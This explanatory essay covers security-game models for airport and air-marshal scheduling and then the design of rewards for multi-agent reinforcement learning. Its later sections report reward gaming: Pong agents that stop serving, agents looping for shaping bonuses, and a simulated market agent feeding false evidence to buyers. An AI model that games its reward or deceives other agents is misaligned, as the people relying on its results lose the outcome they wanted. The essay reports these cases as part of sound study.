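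Misjudging one flight out of 2,571 would probably do little harm, but with this shortcut, an expert who gives a destination the wrong value distorts the payoffs for every flight that goes there. Those errors all run in the same direction, so an attacker may find all of those flights under-protected. The formula that combines the attributes matters just as much. If danger comes from a combination of attributes, such as a full aircraft flying over a crowded city, a formula that only adds them will miss it.

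The developers also had to decide what counted as a target. An air marshal flies a tour, such as one flight out and another back, but an attacker needs only one flight. IRIS therefore let the defender choose tours and the attacker choose single flights. Tsai and colleagues explain why treating whole tours as targets would fail. Suppose flights A and B are of medium value, C is very valuable, D is nearly worthless, and marshals have to fly either A and B or C and D. If the two pairs have the same total value, a model with tours as targets will cover them equally, but an attacker will choose C.

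In *Security Applications* (December 2009), Pita, Bellamane and colleagues wrote that a domain as large as air travel could require hundreds of thousands of parameters. The attribute method had made this manageable, but they still called developing a game model "very labor intensive".

### Evidence that the schedules were better

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with uniform randomisation, which gives every road or terminal the same chance of a patrol. On one Friday's data, six dog teams scored −1.47 when placed uniformly at random. With ARMOR's probabilities, six teams scored 4.50 and three scored 1.37.

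The score was the police's expected payoff, calculated from the payoffs that ARMOR's makers had entered. With the same number of teams, ARMOR could not have scored lower than uniform randomisation, because that is one of the strategies its solver searches over. The comparison shows that the weighting helps the police more than three extra dog teams would, if the payoffs are right. It can't test the payoffs themselves, and Pita and colleagues acknowledge that the schedules are optimal "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled".

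They also tested whether the schedule was sensitive to the mix of two attacker types. Its probabilities stayed the same as one type's share rose from 10% to 90%. This is reassuring about one set of doubtful inputs, but they didn't vary the payoffs. In the example with two terminals, changing one payoff by 2 was enough to make the attacker choose a different target.

Tests of IRIS on real flight data used made-up payoffs. In the largest test, uniform randomisation did 19% worse than IRIS, and a simple weighting by the attacker's payoffs did 9% worse. The tests show that the algorithm can handle a game of this size, but they did not test the payoffs that FAMS would enter.

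The best argument for ARMOR hardly depends on payoffs. The police had meant their earlier schedules to be partly random, but Jain and colleagues found that no checkpoint ever appeared in the same place two days running. Anyone who saw a checkpoint on a road therefore knew the road would be clear the next day. Choosing locations with a computer's random numbers removes that pattern even if every payoff is wrong.

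Officers recorded 4 drug offences at checkpoints in the 15 months before ARMOR was introduced and 30 in 2008, and on one day in January 2009 they found 16 handguns and several rifles. But the number of checkpoints had also changed, and Jain and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the figures. The drivers officers caught were also probably not the kind of people the model describes, who watch the checkpoints for weeks before choosing a road. Senior police officers praised the system, one of them in testimony to Congress.

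Jain and colleagues explain why they didn't run a controlled trial. They would have had to alternate between the old and new methods for six months to a year while passenger numbers, politics and the number of plotters stayed constant. Attackers respond to the security they observe, so they would have behaved differently under alternating methods than under either method alone. The police would also have had to use what they believed was the worse method half the time, and to publish details they wanted to keep secret. Even a perfect trial would probably have recorded no terrorist attacks under either method.

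### Ranges instead of numbers

An expert who can't say whether an attacker's reward is 28 or 30 may be willing to say that it lies between 20 and 40. One option is to put probabilities on the possible values, as Harsanyi did. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) argues that in counter-terrorism these probabilities can be nearly as hard to assess as the payoffs. It uses only the ranges and compares two cautious ways of choosing a schedule.

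In one example, a defender has one guard for three targets. The defender knows its own payoffs exactly, but knows only that the attacker's reward at each target is between 0 and 10 and the penalty is between −4 and 0.

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 |

Under the maximin rule, the defender chooses the schedule with the best worst case. The attacker might want target 1, where the defender gets −7 plus the probability that the guard is there. Keeping the guard at target 1 all the time therefore guarantees −6, and no other schedule guarantees as much. But it leaves the other two targets unguarded to save at most 1 point at target 1.

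Regret is the difference between the defender's payoff from a schedule and the best payoff the defender could have got by knowing the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the attacker only wants target 2. The maximin schedule gives the defender −6. If the defender had known which target the attacker wanted, they could have covered it almost all the time and got nearly 5, so the regret is about 11.

Under the minimax regret rule, the defender chooses the schedule whose largest possible regret is smallest. Nguyen and colleagues report that this schedule covers the targets 34%, 44% and 22% of the time, with a maximum regret of 6.2. If the attacker only wants target 2, the defender now gets 0.44 × 5 + 0.56 × (−6) = −1.16, which is about 6.2 less than 5. If the attacker only wants target 3, the defender gets −3.24, which is about 6.2 less than 3.

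However, the reported 6.2 seems too low. Suppose the attacker's reward and penalty are 3 and −4 at target 1, 1 and 0 at target 2, and 0 and −4 at target 3. Under this schedule the attacker prefers target 1, and the defender gets −6.66. Covering target 1 for 38% of the time and target 2 for 62% would have moved the attack to target 2 and given the defender 0.82, so the regret is about 7.5. Nguyen and colleagues find the worst case with an approximate algorithm, which may have missed cases like this one. Their main point still holds, since 7.5 is far below 11.

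The new schedule achieves this improvement while lowering the defender's worst payoff only slightly, from −6 to −6.66. Oddly, adding an option nobody ends up using can change which of the other options minimax regret selects. Both rules also fail if the true payoff lies outside the expert's range.

If the maximum regret is still too high, the defender can ask the expert to narrow the ranges. Each question covers the attacker's reward and penalty at one target, and the expert says separately whether each is above the midpoint of its range. If the reward is between 0 and 10, for example, the expert says whether it is more than 5, which halves the range.

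The order of the questions matters because halving a range may not change what the defender should do. The most thorough method that Nguyen and colleagues tested calculates how much each of the four possible replies about a target would reduce the maximum regret, then selects the target with the largest average reduction. A quicker method looks at the attacker payoffs that cause the current maximum regret and selects the question that would reduce regret the most if the answer ruled out those payoffs.

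Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods on randomly generated games. With five targets, the thorough method reduced regret slightly more than the others but took about 20 times as long. With 20 targets, it was too slow to use, but the quick method reduced regret significantly faster than asking about random targets and took only 8% longer to run.

No security expert took part, so the tests don't show whether people can reliably tell if a terrorist's reward is above 5. The method would also be slow for a problem as large as the air marshals', which had thousands of flights. Finding the minimax regret schedule for just 50 targets took about ten minutes, and this would have to be repeated after every answer.

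### Attackers who make mistakes

So far the attacker has always picked the best available target. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced a more forgiving model, quantal response, in 1995. It assumes that people make mistakes, and that they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability of an attack on target t is

qₜ = exp(λUₜ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

where Uₜ is the attacker's expected payoff at target t, and the sum runs over all targets. If λ is 0 the attacker chooses completely at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target.

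In the example with two terminals, the attacker expected 6 from each. A quantal attacker would therefore attack each half the time, and the defender would get −6 on average instead of the −5 predicted under the convention about ties. With λ = 0.76, a value estimated in an earlier experiment, the defender can improve this to −5.8 by covering the main terminal 58% of the time instead of 60%. The attacker then chooses the main terminal 71% of the time.

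MATCH, a robust alternative that James Pita and colleagues proposed in 2012, limits how much an attacker's mistakes can harm the defender, without trying to predict those mistakes. If the attacker's choice is worse for the attacker than the best option by some amount, the defender may lose at most β times that amount. In experiments with more than 100 sets of payoffs, MATCH beat the leading method based on quantal response, even when there was plenty of data for estimating that method's λ.

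Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, answered in 2013 with a variant of quantal response. They replaced the attacker's expected payoff with a subjective utility:

w₁x + w₂Rᵃ + w₃Pᵃ

The new model adds the probability of coverage to the payoffs instead of multiplying by it. The result isn't an expected payoff, but it may be closer to how people judge a target. From the choices of 33 people, Nguyen and colleagues estimated weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Ten percentage points of extra coverage therefore deterred people about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7. On 100 other sets of payoffs, the new model's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

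They then had people play the attacker in an online game based on the Los Angeles terminals. The players included paid online workers and 27 current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. The table shows how often, over 22 sets of payoffs, the defender earned significantly more with the new model or with MATCH.

| Players | Targets | New model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
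|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, same weights | 24 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, weights re-estimated | 24 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts came closer to perfect play than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. Even so, a schedule designed for perfect attackers did worse against them than the new model did in all 22 cases, and significantly worse in 19. MATCH did better once Nguyen and colleagues gave it the subjective utility and tuned β. Against that version, the new model did significantly better in 5 cases and worse in 3.

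These experiments are good evidence that it pays to model how people choose. But the players saw every payoff and every coverage probability on the screen, and the defender's algorithm used the same payoffs. A real defender has to guess what the attacker wants before predicting how the attacker will choose. (Analysts can try to learn attackers' utilities from past attacks, which has its own difficulties.)

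*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a defender's model of the attacker is wrong. The defender hides decoys in a computer network, with payoffs derived from public severity scores for real software flaws. In the main game, which has 16 machines, the standard strategy had an expected payoff of −76.92 for the defender. It left the attacker indifferent between five machines. A quantal attacker, who favors better options but doesn't always choose the best one, split the attacks among them, so the defender got about −77.4. The parameter λ measures how strongly the attacker favors better options. For every combination of assumed and true λ tested, a strategy designed for quantal attackers beat the standard one by 0.03 to 0.49.

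Those margins are small, but relying on ties can lead to much larger losses. With an older version of the severity scores, the standard strategy was supposed to yield −63.1 on the same network but yielded about −80.

Rahman and colleagues also tried a single quantal strategy against 18 simulated attackers, several of which followed other decision rules. It beat the standard strategy against 12 of them, made no real difference against 2, and lost narrowly against 4 that mostly or always went for one best target. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate set of 25 games with rescaled payoffs. Because Rahman and colleagues solved each of these games again with its new payoffs, the results, like the sensitivity test for ARMOR, don't show what happens to a defender who has the payoffs wrong.

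Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, describes a 2025 method by Gan and colleagues that protects the defender against any response close to the attacker's best one. Sinha's own model lets each side have its own attitude to risk. One version values an uncertain reward X at

−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)]

where E means the average and a larger θ means more caution. With θ = 1, a fair coin toss between 0 and 1 is worth about 0.38 instead of 0.5. In experiments with data from a national park in Cameroon, more cautious poachers spread their attacks over more places, and the best patrols changed accordingly.

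Sinha's model separates rewards from attitudes to risk, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities combine. The separation is convenient when the rewards are quantities such as money or animals, but somebody then has to estimate a poacher's attitude to risk, θ, as well as the rewards.

### What became of the deployments

ARMOR had been in use for more than two years when Jain and colleagues published their account in 2010. FAMS began piloting IRIS in October 2009, after an internal evaluation whose details it kept secret. Quantal response came into practical use with PROTECT, a system for scheduling patrols of US ports.

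A 2016 GAO audit, also titled *Federal Air Marshal Service*, found that FAMS still relied heavily on judgement. FAMS considered its travel budget and staff numbers, but not risk, when dividing resources between domestic and international flights. When it revised its domestic strategy in 2014, it consulted experts to choose which areas to focus on, but didn't systematically collect their views or turn them into risk values. HSToday, a homeland security news site, quotes the audit as saying that FAMS consulted 30 experts about their "intuitive, qualitative perceptions" of threats and vulnerabilities.

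FAMS officials replied that they had been updating a strategy, not conducting a study. The audit's findings show that FAMS had not extended numerical payoffs to the larger decisions about where marshals should go. They don't establish whether FAMS was still using IRIS, which picks flights for a given number of marshals after those larger decisions have been made.

Federal law now requires the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the Federal Air Marshal Service (FAMS), to try to acquire automated scheduling based on current risk models. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, the agency must also hire an independent body to check the risk analysis used to deploy the marshals.

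## Why are objectives harder to specify for several learning agents than for one?

The Los Angeles police had to put numbers on their own losses and guess an attacker's, but they could keep those numbers fixed while a computer solved the game. A programmer who trains several agents together has to write a reward function for each, and what one agent learns changes which actions bring the others reward. Reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that a single stream of numbers can express a goal. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) argues that this assumption needs extending when there are several agents. A group's task can't be expressed as one agent's total reward, and agents that each maximise their own reward may do badly together.

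The programmer may have to turn one goal into a reward for each agent, as when a fire service uses eight robots to put out a fire. In a marketplace whose agents belong to different people, there is no single goal to start from, so somebody has to decide how much each owner's interests count.

### Whose utility counts for how much?

Suppose Ana and Ben each own an agent, and each agent can cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is Ana's utility and the second is Ben's.

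| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana's agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both owners end up with 1. A programmer might try to fix this by rewarding each agent with the sum of the two utilities. The sum is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so both agents will cooperate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the same change as a warning, because it creates a different game with a different answer.

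The sum also depends on the units of utility, which are arbitrary. If the programmer multiplies all of Ana's numbers by 10, the sum becomes 33 if both agents cooperate and 50 if Ana's agent defects while Ben's cooperates. Both agents then work towards the outcome that Ben likes least, although neither owner's preferences have changed.

The programmer could rescale the numbers so that each person's best outcome is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0. That puts everyone on the same scale, but it gives someone who hardly cares about the result as much weight as someone whose livelihood depends on it. Adding up money instead treats a dollar as equally important to a rich owner and a poor one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen in arguing that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on people's assessments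 of their own utility. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and it will go against some people's values.

Most of the technical work concerns the other job, in which everyone agrees on the goal.

### Which robot helped?

The simplest reward for a team gives every agent the team's score. This can't encourage an agent to work against the team, but the agent learns little about its own contribution, because it can get the same score whether its action was useful, redundant or had no effect. Working out how much each agent contributed to a joint outcome is called credit assignment. A shared score can also be hard to deliver. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that in a large communications network, every router would need to know the whole network's throughput at every step.

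In 1999 David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

Here G is the team's score. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that one version, called "wonderful life utility", compares the world with one in which the agent "had never existed."

Suppose three robots inspect the cells of a warehouse floor, and the team scores one point for each cell that at least one robot covers. Robots A and B each cover cells 1 to 3, and robot C covers cells 4 and 5, so the team scores 5.

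| Robot | Shared reward | Cells the robot covers | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

If B moves to cells 6 to 8, the team's score rises to 8. A reward that counts B's own cells stays at 3, so it gives B no reason to move. The shared reward rises by 3 for C as well as B, although C did nothing new. B's difference reward goes from 0 to 3, and C's stays at 2.

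The second term in the formula leaves B out, so nothing B does can change that term, and B's reward rises by exactly as much as the team's score. The same holds for every agent and action. An agent therefore can't raise its own difference reward without raising the team's score, and the game has the same Nash equilibria as it would with a shared reward.

Difference rewards don't solve every problem of teamwork. A and B both get 0, so both have a reason to leave. If both move to cells 6 to 8, they duplicate each other and leave cells 1 to 3 uncovered. The rewards also don't divide up the score, since they add up to 2 when the team has earned 5. They can also discourage a robot from waiting for help. If an apple is too heavy for one robot, a robot that stands beside it alone gets 0, just as it would for wandering off. A variant called D++ deals with this by calculating how much the score would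 change if imaginary copies of the robot were added.

### Running the world again without one agent

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what would have happened without the agent. In the warehouse this is simple arithmetic, because the score has a known formula and depends only on the robots' positions. It is harder for a fire that spreads at random, because nobody can observe how the fire would have spread without one of the crews.

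Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulated fire that can be replayed from any moment. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight it on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. At each step, the program removes one agent's water or digging, runs the step again, and rewards the agent for the burning it prevented. Both runs use the same random numbers for the spread of the fire. In a test with separate random numbers, the variance of the reward was 934 times larger and nearly half of the rewards were negative, even though fighting the fire could never make it worse.

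Moghaddasi then trained teams with the same learning algorithm but different rewards, repeating the training eight times for each reward. The burn score measures how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower is better.

| Reward | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared by the whole team | 26.6% |
| Local: cells treated on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |

The difference reward did better than each of the others in all eight comparisons. It also did better every time after Moghaddasi made two changes to the rules, including one that forced ground crews to carry their own water. In one fire chosen in advance, crews trained with the difference reward stayed at the fire's edge and put it out by step 69, with a burn score of 4%. When crews were trained with the shared reward, the same fire was still spreading at step 100, and the burn score was about 18%.

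This reward is also biased, because it counts only the burning prevented in the current step. A crew that clears a strip of ground to stop the fire ten steps later gets no reward for the burning this prevents. Moghaddasi suggests replaying several steps, which would take more computation.

Most real systems can't be rerun to see what a different action would have done, so programmers often train a second network, called a critic, to estimate it. Moghaddasi also tested such a critic, and teams trained on its estimates scored 27.0%, no better than with the shared reward. Four of these critics predicted the team's total reward very well, accounting for more than 90% of its variation, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. This can happen because the total depends much more on the fire than on any one crew. If the state of the fire can move the total by 100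 and one crew's action moves it by 1, an estimate that is off by 10 is still good enough to predict the total but useless for judging the crew. The critics also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, which have quite different abilities.

These findings come from one simulator and one family of critics. Half of the teams trained on estimated credit got stuck during training, but removing the setting that caused this didn't help. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) uses a different method when the formula for the reward is unknown. The program learns to estimate the reward itself and calculates the differences from that estimate.

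Teams of language models are easier to replay in one respect, because the text so far fully records the situation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent, keeps the others fixed and measures the change in the joint result. But the remaining agents may never have worked without the missing one. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each contribute findings about a region and a final agent combines them into a report. Removing one contribution measures both how useful it was and how well the final agent copes with an unfamiliar gap. If the final agent can guess what is missing, an agent that did good work gets little credit.

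### Bonuses that leave the equilibria alone

An agent may also have to wait a long time before it gets any reward, so programmers often add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. A badly chosen bonus can be worth more than the goal. If a robot gets a reward of 1 every time it steps towards an apple, it can keep collecting reward by stepping back and forth forever without picking the apple up.

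In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this with one agent. The programmer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's weight on the future. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the potential is 1 next to the apple and 0 one step away. Stepping towards the apple earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.9 when discounted by one step. The round trip therefore earns exactly nothing. Over an endless run, all the bonuses cancel except −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't affect.

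*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the proof to several agents learning together. Shaping of this kind does not alter the game's Nash equilibria, because it changes each agent's total reward by an amount that no strategy can influence. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) shows that the guarantee also holds when the potentials change during learning. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a converse, that any bonus without this form changes the equilibria of some game.

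But a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents learn. Suppose two robots can each go to a light apple worth 1, or to a heavy apple that needs both of them and is worth 3 to each. Both going to the heavy apple is an equilibrium, because a robot that switched would get 1 instead of 3. Both collecting light apples is also an equilibrium, because a robot alone at the heavy apple gets 0. A programmer can satisfy the theorem by giving high potential to squares near either kind of apple. High potential near the light apples will probably produce robots that get 1 each, while high potential near the heavy apple makes the better outcome more likely.

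*An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* says that, in theory, shaping changes only the agent's exploration. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping can make performance better or worse, depending on the situation and the programmer's hunches. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) proposes using a separate optimisation to find the bonus that leads the agents to the best equilibrium. That requires a measure of which equilibrium is best, which again raises the problem of weighing the agents' interests when they have different owners.

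Good hunches can help a lot. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues added potentials to difference rewards. Their agents learned up to 23.8 times faster, or reached joint strategies up to 196% better, than with difference rewards alone. These best results relied on prior knowledge of the problem. Potential-based shaping also preserves the equilibria of the original reward, so it doesn't correct a reward that was wrong.

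### Two ping-pong players and a change of sign

Changes that do alter the game can have abrupt effects. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) trained two agents to play the video game Pong against each other. A player who missed the ball always got −1. The player who scored got ρ, which was the only thing that varied. It ranged from 1, as in the normal game, down to −1, where both players lose equally whenever a point ends.

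| ρ, reward for scoring | Hits per point | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 ± 1.0 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 ± 0.5 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 ± 0.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 ± 0.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 ± 535 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 ± 543 | 393 |

Halving the reward for scoring made little difference to the length of the rallies. But when the reward was lowered from −0.5 to −0.75, the average rally went from about 6 hits to about 400. Rally lengths varied widely because the agents had found a way to bounce the ball straight back and forth along the edge of the screen, more or less indefinitely, in some games but not in others.

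The incentives do not explain where the jump occurred. Each point lowers the pair's combined reward by 1 − ρ, so whenever ρ is below 1, they would maximize that reward by never ending a point. At ρ = −0.5, each player also loses reward no matter who scores, yet these agents kept the ball going no longer than the competitive ones. Tampuu and colleagues suspected that their learning algorithm was part of the cause and that more accurate estimates of future rewards might have produced cooperation at higher values of ρ. The averages also cover only ten games played after training, so the exact position of the jump may not mean much.

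The reward had a different side effect on serving times. Whoever scored had to press a button to restart the game. With ρ at 0 or below, the agents could only lose points by playing, so they learned not to press it. The game restarted after about 400 frames only because the agents occasionally acted at random. This is a sensible response to the reward, but it would annoy a person who wanted to watch two cooperative players.

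### The rewards behind OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five had a much longer reward function. Winning a game of Dota 2 can take 20,000 decisions, so the engineers also rewarded the program for things that good players generally value. According to Berner and colleagues, destroying certain towers added 3 to the reward, each unit of gold added 0.006, and losing a hero (the character each player controls) subtracted 1. Winning added 5 for each hero. Early in the game, a hero therefore got about as much reward for collecting 833 gold as for winning.

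Some of the entries corrected for others. Killing an enemy hero, which sounds desirable, had a reward of −0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill were already rewarded so heavily that the engineers had to offset some of it. Heroes also become far more powerful as the game goes on and earn more rewards. To keep the program from neglecting the opening, the engineers shrank all rewards except the one for winning by 40% for every ten minutes of play. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss.

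The "team spirit" weight τ determined how far the five heroes shared their rewards:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned, and ρ̄ is the average over the team. Suppose one of the five heroes earns 1 and the rest earn nothing. At τ = 0 that hero keeps it all. At τ = 0.3 it gets 0.76 and each of the others gets 0.06. At τ = 1 each of the five gets 0.2.

The engineers' goal corresponded to τ = 1, since only the team can win, but at the start of training the program improved fastest with τ = 0. Values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook 0. Berner and colleagues explain that a beginner learns basic fighting skills more easily from rewards for its own actions. They started their long training runs at τ = 0.3 and gradually raised the value.

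Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping. They acknowledge that the method's guarantees don't apply to their reward, but it worked anyway. They wrote the reward function at the start of the project, using their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. In a smaller experiment, they based the reward only on wins and losses. To their surprise, the program learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently, though it needed far more practice.

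This is the best evidence in favour of writing rewards by hand for several agents, but the conditions were favourable. The engineers knew the game well, all five heroes ran on copies of one network, and everybody agreed on what winning meant. If a bonus for gold had taught the program to hoard it and lose, the engineers would have seen the mistake in the results within days.

### What experts do when they write a reward

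In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to solve a small problem.

The problem had a single agent on a grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it got thirsty at random. The participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, as well as a learning algorithm and its settings.

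A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, captures the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added something to it, and 53% wrote a reward whose best strategy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, as a halfway stage, and −1 for being both, which made standing at the water and drinking forever the best strategy.

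Most participants ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned rewards in that order. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up the rewards over time, and that a small reward collected on every step can outweigh a large one that takes many steps to reach.

The rewards also tended to suit one algorithm. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy cases. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier attempt did much better than the final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms, while their submitted reward scored 1,031. The 68% may overstate the problem, because Booth and colleagues ignored the algorithm settings each participant had chosen and counted a failure on any one of the three algorithms.

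That objection doesn't apply to a larger computer experiment in which Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent learned from them, once with γ at 0.99 and once at 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07, so how well a reward function worked at one setting gave almost no indication of how well it would work at the other.

The study covered one agent and counted errors rather than engineering hours, so it can't show how much longer it takes to specify rewards for several learners. It does suggest why this may be harder: each agent's partners are part of the conditions in which it learns, and they keep changing. If a reward's effectiveness can depend so heavily on γ, it may also depend on how quickly a teammate learns. But Booth and colleagues didn't test this, and OpenAI's experience shows that developers' first attempt at a reward can sometimes be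 good enough.

### A reward as an unfinished contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that better design can't remove all such errors. They compare a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that such contracts are usually impossible. People can't foresee every circumstance, it costs too much to think through and write down the rest, and courts can't check some of the things that matter. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

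Programmers face much the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable." They borrow an example from Dario Amodei and colleagues in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and somebody later puts a vase in its path. The robot gets no reward for avoiding the vase, so it knocks the vase over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase even though their contract doesn't mention it either, because the law, their reputation and their conscience supply the missing term.

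In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, it can be better to pay less for the measurable ones. A teacher who earns a bonus for test scores will spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. A car is easy to reward for arriving quickly but hard to reward for making room for other drivers, so a strong reward for speed may make it worse to share a road with. This problem is more common with several learners, because much of what an agent should do is stay out of the others' way.

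Another remedy from economics is to sell the business to the worker, who then bears all the consequences. The equivalent for an AI system is a reward based on the overall result. This works for one agent, at least if someone can measure that result. But eight agents can't each own the whole business in any useful sense. Rewarding each of them for the overall result is the same as giving them a shared reward, which has the credit assignment problem.

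The Pong players that avoided serving fit the argument well, since nobody had thought to include a term about serving. The hungry agent fits it less well, because the complete and correct reward was known, short and good enough to learn from, and half of the experts still made the avoidable error of replacing it with a wrong one. In a closed world like a grid or a video game, a programmer can often state the goal exactly, and the hard part is finding a reward that an agent can learn from. Contracts are incomplete mainly because the world is open, and a robot in somebody's house is closer to that situation than a grid or a video game is.

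The argument also doesn't establish how much harm an incomplete reward will do. OpenAI Five's list of bonuses left out nearly everything a good player knows, and the program still beat the world champions. Agents built on language models since 2018 have already learned that people don't want their vases broken, and could in principle fill in what the reward leaves out, as the human mover does. Some researchers now use language models to write the reward itself. But an agent that has learned a norm may not follow it when its reward favours something else, and in a market the agents' owners may disagree about what the unwritten terms are.

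### When everyone's measure goes up

A single agent can make a measure that only approximates its goal unreliable by optimizing it too far, as the teacher does with test scores. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes five further failures that can occur when several agents each pursue such a measure. Agents may jointly push a system into a state none of them expected, or waste resources competing when their goals are compatible. An agent may also exploit a rival's flawed model, give the rival false or selected evidence, or tamper directly with the rival's goal.

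Suppose three fishing fleets each judge themselves by their own catch. The true goal, G, equals the total catch if that total is 10 or less. Above 10, the fish population collapses and G is minus the total. If each fleet catches 3, G = 9. If one fleet raises its catch to 4, G rises to 10. But if all three do, the total is 12 and G = −12, even though every fleet's own measure has improved.

Testing the fleets one at a time would not have revealed the danger, because each fleet's change was harmless as long as the other fleets didn't change. This is the part of Manheim's argument that requires several agents. A single fleet that didn't know the limit could also have exceeded it, but testing that fleet at its full catch would have revealed the danger.

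The difference reward would prevent this collapse. Removing one fleet lowers the total from 12 to 8, so each fleet's difference reward is −12 − 8 = −20, which gives it a strong reason to cut back. But calculating this reward requires knowing the limit, and Manheim observes that people often don't identify such limits until something breaks.

In Manheim's best-known real case, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Each program set its price as a fixed multiple of the other's. If one always charges 1.25 times its rival's price and the other charges 0.99 times, every round multiplies the prices by about 1.24, and a $100 book costs more than $10 million after 55 rounds. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price. The case is good evidence that simple agents can interact badly, but weak evidence for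 Manheim's broader claim about optimisation, because these programs weren't learning or optimising anything.

Most of Manheim's other models are sketches without data. In 2018, Manheim conceded that the failures seen by then had been "minimally disruptive", but predicted that more sophisticated agents would make them worse. This prediction has since gained some support from Microsoft's simulated marketplace, where the dishonest restaurant fed false evidence to the buying agents, much as Manheim described. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly resisted the deception, so greater sophistication can also protect an agent.

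If the fleets belong to different companies, telling all of them the limit may not be enough to keep the total catch within it. One fleet could bring the total down to 10 by cutting its catch from 4 to 2, but each company would prefer that another company make the cut. A government can impose quotas, but it then has to decide how much of the catch each company deserves.

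## Can utilities be inferred from behaviour or stated preferences?

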